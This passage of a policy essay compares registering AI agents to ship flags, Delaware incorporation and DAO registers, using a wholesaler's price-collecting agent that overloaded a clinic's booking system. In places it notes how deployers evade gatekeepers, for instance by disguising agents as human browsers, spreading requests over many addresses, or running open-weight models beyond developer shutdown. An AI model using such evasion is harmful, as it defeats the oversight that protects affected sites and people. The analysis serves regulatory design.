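| Cloud hosts | The hosting company | Servers and network access | Use its own computers, a careless host or stolen accounts |
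| App stores | Apple or Google | A place in the store | Offer a website or direct download |
| Websites | The site or its security provider | Pages, accounts and data | Make the agent look like a human visitor |

Card networks have shown the most power. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments on the pornography site Pornhub after reports that it hosted videos of child abuse. Within days the site removed millions of videos from users whose identity it had not verified. Banks have their own reason to be careful about which merchants they sign up, because they may have to refund cardholders if a merchant closes without delivering.

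Mastercard also keeps a list of merchants that banks have dropped, which other banks check before accepting a new customer. An entry normally lasts five years and can name the owners as well as the company, so forming a new company does not guarantee a clean record. Mastercard now requires shopping agents to register before they can use its agent payment service. But these checks apply only to agents that take or make payments, and the wholesaler's agent was only reading prices.

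A cloud host can switch off a harmful agent in minutes, whatever its registration, but until then the host may know little more about the customer than their payment card details. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American hosts to verify the identity of foreign customers. These checks would not stop agents that use stolen credentials, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

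App stores are easier to get around. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores while Italy's data-protection regulator was questioning the company. DeepSeek said it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Italians lost an easy way to install the app, but anyone could still download the model's weights and run the model elsewhere.

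Websites are the gatekeepers that matter most to the clinic, but deployers can decline to identify their agent. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent entered customers' accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user should have the same access as the user. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant to promote, so it may not decide which agents to admit on safety alone.

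A port authority has a public duty to inspect ships and must let owners appeal against detention. A private gatekeeper mainly protects itself and its customers, and may turn away a careful deployer because that is cheaper than investigating. EU law gives deployers a little protection by requiring hosts and app stores to give reasons when they suspend an account.

The clinic's hosting service could have protected the booking system without knowing who owned the agent, by limiting the number of requests from any one visitor. The limit would have applied whether or not the visitor was an agent, and wherever its deployer had registered it. A deployer could get past the limit by spreading requests over thousands of addresses, but would then find it hard to argue that the damage was an accident.

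## How far AI agents resemble ships

Port authorities can discipline foreign ships because ships must come into harbour and are valuable. Like a ship, an AI agent can work in one country while registered in another, but the two differ in how easily their owners can move them and in what a court or an official can seize.

| Feature | Ship | AI agent | Effect on regulatory arbitrage by deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
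| Identity | One hull with a permanent number | Copies that may last seconds | Easier |
| Changing register | Days or weeks | Minutes | Easier |
| Value to a claimant | Often tens of millions of dollars | Almost nothing per copy | Easier |
| What it depends on | Ports | Computing power, and often one developer's model | Harder with a closed model, easier with a downloaded one |
| Owner's other business | Often none | Often local staff, premises and customers | Usually harder |

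### Why agents can move more easily

A ship keeps one IMO number from construction to scrapping, and the owner must mark it permanently on the hull. Some owners forge the number, but they still have to disguise a ship that may be 200 metres long. An agent has no hull to mark, which is part of why agents are hard to count. It may not even have a single location, since Arbel and colleagues point out that one conversation with a language model can run on chips in several parts of the world.

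To change a ship's flag, the owner usually needs the consent of the bank that holds the mortgage, then has to take the ship off the old register and get new certificates. Suppose this costs $60,000, including lost time, and the owner wants to escape a rule that costs $20,000 a year. The owner would need three years to recover the cost. A deployer facing the same rule could pay country B's $200 fee and recover it within four days.

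Lenders also affect which flag a shipowner chooses. A ship mortgage is poor security if the register keeps bad records, so lenders prefer established registers. Nobody lends money against a copy of an agent, so deployers don't face this pressure.

The company behind an agent can move as well. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found that six let companies transfer their registration both in and out, while China and Japan allowed neither. The simplest way to move is to form a second company abroad, sell it the first company's assets and dissolve the first, which may leave no public record. Delaware and Nevada also let a foreign company exist under their law and its home country's law at the same time, so it can leave quickly if either government becomes hostile.

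A register of agents is only as reliable as the company registers behind it. LoPucki describes an experiment in which the political scientist J.C. Sharman asked 54 firms in 22 countries to set up a company without certified proof of who he was. Of the 45 that gave a valid reply, 17 were willing to do it with only a credit card and a postal address. Sharman published this in 2011, and some countries have since tightened their rules. But if an agent's entry names a company set up this way as the deployer, the clinic could look it up and still not know whom to pursue.

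Claimants also lose the remedy of arrest, because a court that seized the wholesaler's agent would hold only a file that the wholesaler could copy again. But LoPucki notes that governments can still seize any assets a foreign company keeps in their territory. A bond deposited in country C would therefore partly serve the purpose of an arrested ship, by giving claimants something valuable that the deployer could not move.

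### What ties agents down

An agent that runs on a closed model sends its requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can suspend the account within seconds, wherever the deployer is, whereas a port authority has to wait for the ship to arrive. Country C could therefore require developers who sell models in C to refuse service to agents without an approved ID. If the developer applied this rule to every agent that visits websites in C, the wholesaler would gain nothing by registering in B.

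Few companies develop leading models, so C would have few to deal with, whereas ships can choose among thousands of ports. But a developer earns money from the deployers it would have to refuse, and it may not know which countries an agent's actions affect. C would have to inspect the developers to know whether they were really checking.

Most deployers also have stronger ties to their home country than shipowners do. A shipping company's main assets are mobile, and it can move its office to Monaco or Dubai. The wholesaler has a warehouse, staff and customers in country A. Country A could require insurance for every agent that a business directs from its territory, wherever the agent is registered, and the wholesaler would be unlikely to move its warehouse to avoid a premium. Shipowners' home countries had a similar option, but many preferred to relax their own rules to keep the industry.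 But a firm that only sells software could threaten to leave, as shipowners did.

### Agents built on downloadable models

A developer has no such control over downloaded copies of an open-weight model, because it doesn't see what they do and can't switch them off. Open-weight models are now only a few months behind closed ones, so a register enforced through developers would miss agents nearly as capable as the best.

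*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of model performance. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

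Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers may train their models on public questions, deliberately or not.

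On these figures, a rule that made developers refuse to serve unregistered agents could keep a new ability from those agents for roughly three to ten months. That could be long enough to repair software flaws that a new model is good at finding, but the protection would be temporary.

The clinic's loss did not require a leading model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that open and closed models can both handle tasks of less than eight hours. Collecting prices from websites is well within that range, and a small model on an office computer might be enough.

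Deployers of the largest open models still need suppliers. Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up more than a terabyte of memory at one byte each, so it needs a server with many AI chips. Most deployers would rent one from a host. The host can cut off a customer, but the customer can move the same model to another host the same day, whereas someone who loses access to a closed model has to find a different model.

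According to Mozilla, the United States debated a ban on releasing these models in 2026 and decided against it. A ban would not have recalled the copies people already had or bound the Chinese developers of the leading open model. For these agents, a registrar can impose duties on the deployer but cannot count on a developer to enforce them.

### The market for company charters

American companies were choosing their place of registration before shipowners began moving to Panama. A company can register in any state, even if all its offices are elsewhere, and that state's law governs relations among its directors, managers and shareholders. In the 1890s New Jersey attracted many large companies with permissive rules. The state tightened its rules in 1913, and companies went to Delaware instead. More than a million businesses are now registered there, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants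 to give AI agents their own legal identity*.

William Cary, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, called this competition a race for the bottom in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974). Delaware earned much of its revenue from company fees, and managers largely decided where their companies registered. Cary argued that Delaware therefore wrote its law to please managers at shareholders' expense, and he proposed federal minimum standards.

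Ralph Winter replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that shareholders would notice. If Delaware law let managers take 5% of a company's value for themselves, investors would pay $95 for a share otherwise worth $100, so the company would raise less money. Someone could also buy the company cheaply, replace its managers and register it in a better state. Managers who wanted to raise capital and keep their jobs would have reason to choose a state that protected shareholders.

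In *Law as a Product* (1985), Roberta Romano supported this view with evidence that share prices tended to rise around the time companies changed their state of registration, often to Delaware. She also thought companies could trust Delaware to keep its law in good order because it depended so heavily on their fees. In 1993 she called the competition the "genius of American corporate law".

Later studies compared the value of companies registered in different states. Robert Daines's *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001) used Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. It found that companies registered in Delaware were worth significantly more than similar companies registered elsewhere between 1981 and 1996. Guhan Subramanian's *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) found a difference of only 2–3%, which was limited to small companies and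 disappeared after 1996. Larger companies showed no effect in any year from 1991 to 2002.

In *Firms' Decisions Where to Incorporate* (2003), Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found some support for Cary. States with laws that protect managers against takeovers were better at keeping local companies, which is hard to explain if managers choose the law that shareholders would want. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar (2002) doubted there was much of a race, because they found that only Delaware was making a serious effort to attract public companies.

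That may be changing. Tesla moved its registration to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package. In March 2025, Delaware lawmakers, worried that other companies would follow, made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling owner.

### Why share prices say little about strangers

Winter's reply to Cary assumes that people can refuse a bad deal. Investors can pay less for a share, and lenders can charge more interest. The clinic bought nothing from the wholesaler's company, so it had no price to adjust.

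Studies of firm value could even count harm to outsiders as a benefit. Suppose two identical companies each do $1 million of expected harm to outsiders every year. The first company's state makes it pay in full, while the second's makes it pay only $100,000. The second company keeps $900,000 more a year, so investors would value it more highly. A researcher who looked only at share prices would conclude that the second state had the better law.

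LoPucki argues that where a company is registered affects outsiders as well as the company's internal affairs. The registering state decides what the company must disclose about its owners, and often whether people the company injures can make those owners pay. Scholars have mostly ignored this because they assume that registration affects only internal affairs.

European company law provides a more direct test. Minimum-capital rules are supposed to protect creditors, including people who win damages. In the 1990s a Danish couple formed a company called Centros in Britain, which had no minimum capital requirement for private companies. They planned to do business only in Denmark, where the minimum was 200,000 kroner. Danish officials refused to register a branch, but in 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that they had to.

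*Where Do Firms Incorporate?* (2008), by Marco Becht, Colin Mayer and Hannes Wagner, found that after this and later rulings, many more entrepreneurs from other EU countries registered companies in Britain, mainly to avoid minimum-capital rules and set-up costs at home. In 2008 Germany created a type of company that needs only €1 of capital, compared with €25,000 for its ordinary private company. Denmark later cut its own minimum.

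This closely resembles what critics fear from agent registers. Businesses moved on paper to avoid a rule meant to protect creditors, and their home countries then relaxed the rule. Victims may have lost little, since €25,000 would not have covered a serious accident anyway. The EU's member states also had to recognise each other's companies, whereas Country C has no such duty towards B unless it accepts one in a treaty.

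### Registers for organisations run by software

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which members vote and software carries out their decisions, resemble AI-run companies in some ways. Their members may be anonymous and live anywhere. Several American states have competed to register DAOs. Vermont passed its law in 2018, Wyoming in 2021 and Tennessee in 2022. *The Rise and Recognition of the DAO*, by the law firm Kramer Levin, describes all three states as competing to be the "Delaware of DAOs". Utah's law took effect in 2024.

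The terms were not especially lax. Blaszczyk, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition*, compares the first three states:

- **Wyoming** requires "DAO" or a similar label in the name, a public identifier for the software that runs the organisation, and software that can be updated. The organisation dissolves if it takes no action for a year or if no human controls it any longer.
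- **Tennessee** has nearly the same rules. By default, a vote is valid only if a majority of members take part, which is rare in these organisations.
- **Vermont** requires a description of the organisation's purpose and how decentralised it is, as well as procedures for security breaches. It also requires an "administrative member" to deal with outsiders.

Members of a Wyoming DAO do not have to live in the state. According to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *DAOs FAQs*, anyone can register a DAO from anywhere, as long as they appoint someone in Wyoming to receive legal papers.

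The Marshall Islands began registering DAOs as non-profit entities in February 2022. A local company, MIDAO, helps them register (Winston & Strawn, *A New Frontier for DAOs’ Legal Recognition*, 2022). The country later allowed for-profit DAOs to register too.

Few DAOs joined the American registers. In July 2022 there were nearly 5,000 known active DAOs, but fewer than five had registered in Tennessee, according to Kramer Levin. Wyoming had the most registrations but none of the best-known DAOs. Blaszczyk later counted several hundred in Wyoming, at a time when more than 19,000 existed worldwide. If "several hundred" means 500, Wyoming had registered less than 3% of them, and some of its entries may have been inactive.

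### Whether there was a race

LoPucki predicted that states would compete for companies run by software until they hardly regulated them. Blaszczyk disagrees, calling the contest "a race without a cause". The new laws could not be laxer than those on ordinary limited liability companies (LLCs), which already allowed almost everything. In Delaware, the members of an LLC can agree to owe each other no special duties. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that they can even leave an algorithm in sole control, by writing this into the company's agreement and then having the last member withdraw.

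LexDAO (2022), an association of lawyers for these organisations, gave a Wyoming legislative committee the same explanation. It said that a DAO without ties to a particular state wants "maximum flexibility and minimum administrative burden", and that LexDAO members' clients were using ordinary LLCs instead.

Some organisations preferred not to register anywhere. Blaszczyk quotes a letter to an American court in the name of MakerDAO, which runs a digital currency. It said that decentralisation had proved the organisation's "strongest moat against regulatory oversight". Reyes (2025) describes another possibility, a purely contractual joint venture that would not fall under any state's company statute.

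Blaszczyk convincingly explains why the special registers stayed nearly empty, but this is reassuring only to someone who thinks ordinary company law protects outsiders well enough. LoPucki could reply that the race to the bottom was over before the new registers opened.

Wyoming also relaxed its rules further. It amended its DAO law to attract more registrations, and in 2024 it created a legal form that gives non-profit organisations with at least 100 members limited liability without requiring them to register. Uniswap, one of the largest DAOs, voted to adopt this form in 2025. FinRegRag's *The New DAO Model* asks how anyone could serve legal papers on an unincorporated group with no local representative, or enforce a fine against anonymous members, and the clinic would have the same difficulty.

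A report by UNCITRAL (2026), the United Nations commission on trade law, compares the laws of Wyoming, the Marshall Islands and Ras Al Khaimah, one of the United Arab Emirates. It recommends that any model law on DAOs set minimum conditions for one country to recognise another's organisations, instead of copying a national system. Such conditions could prevent a repeat of what happened after the *Centros* ruling, provided they covered compensation for outsiders as well as the organisation's power to make contracts.

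The DAO record is a warning about voluntary registers for AI agents. Delaware's proposed AI-run company would have to compete with the state's ordinary LLC, which needs no committee approval and has no minimum capital. The Next Web notes that a 2023 article in *Science*, co-written by one of the proposal's supporters, found nothing in several states' laws that clearly stops an AI from running a company already. A deployer might accept the extra duties to gain legal certainty or impress customers. The wholesaler wants neither, so it would probably form an LLC.

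### Contracts and accidents

Company charters are a better precedent than ship registration for harm to people who deal with an agent. A seller that distrusts the register an agent is listed on can ask for a deposit, much as an investor pays less for shares in a badly governed company. This protection is weaker for small purchases, because few people will study a foreign register before a $20 sale.

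DAOs belong mainly with this group too. The people who sued the members of bZx DAO had entrusted their cryptocurrency to its software and lost it to a hacker. They could have looked into who was behind the software before using it. Their case provides useful evidence about customers and investors, but very little about strangers.

Shipping fits the clinic's case better. The people whose beaches an oil tanker pollutes have no contract with its owner. Open registers improved their safety records only after ports, insurers and cargo owners began to penalise bad ships. The *Centros* episode also fits, because the rule that entrepreneurs avoided was meant partly to protect creditors who never chose to deal with them.

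Agents on closed models are probably easier to control than ships, because the models' developers can cut them off anywhere in the world. Agents on downloaded models are harder to control than even a shadow tanker, which needs a port to load its oil, a buyer and a hull worth millions. The wholesaler could run a small model on a computer in its own office and start again under another name if anyone complained.
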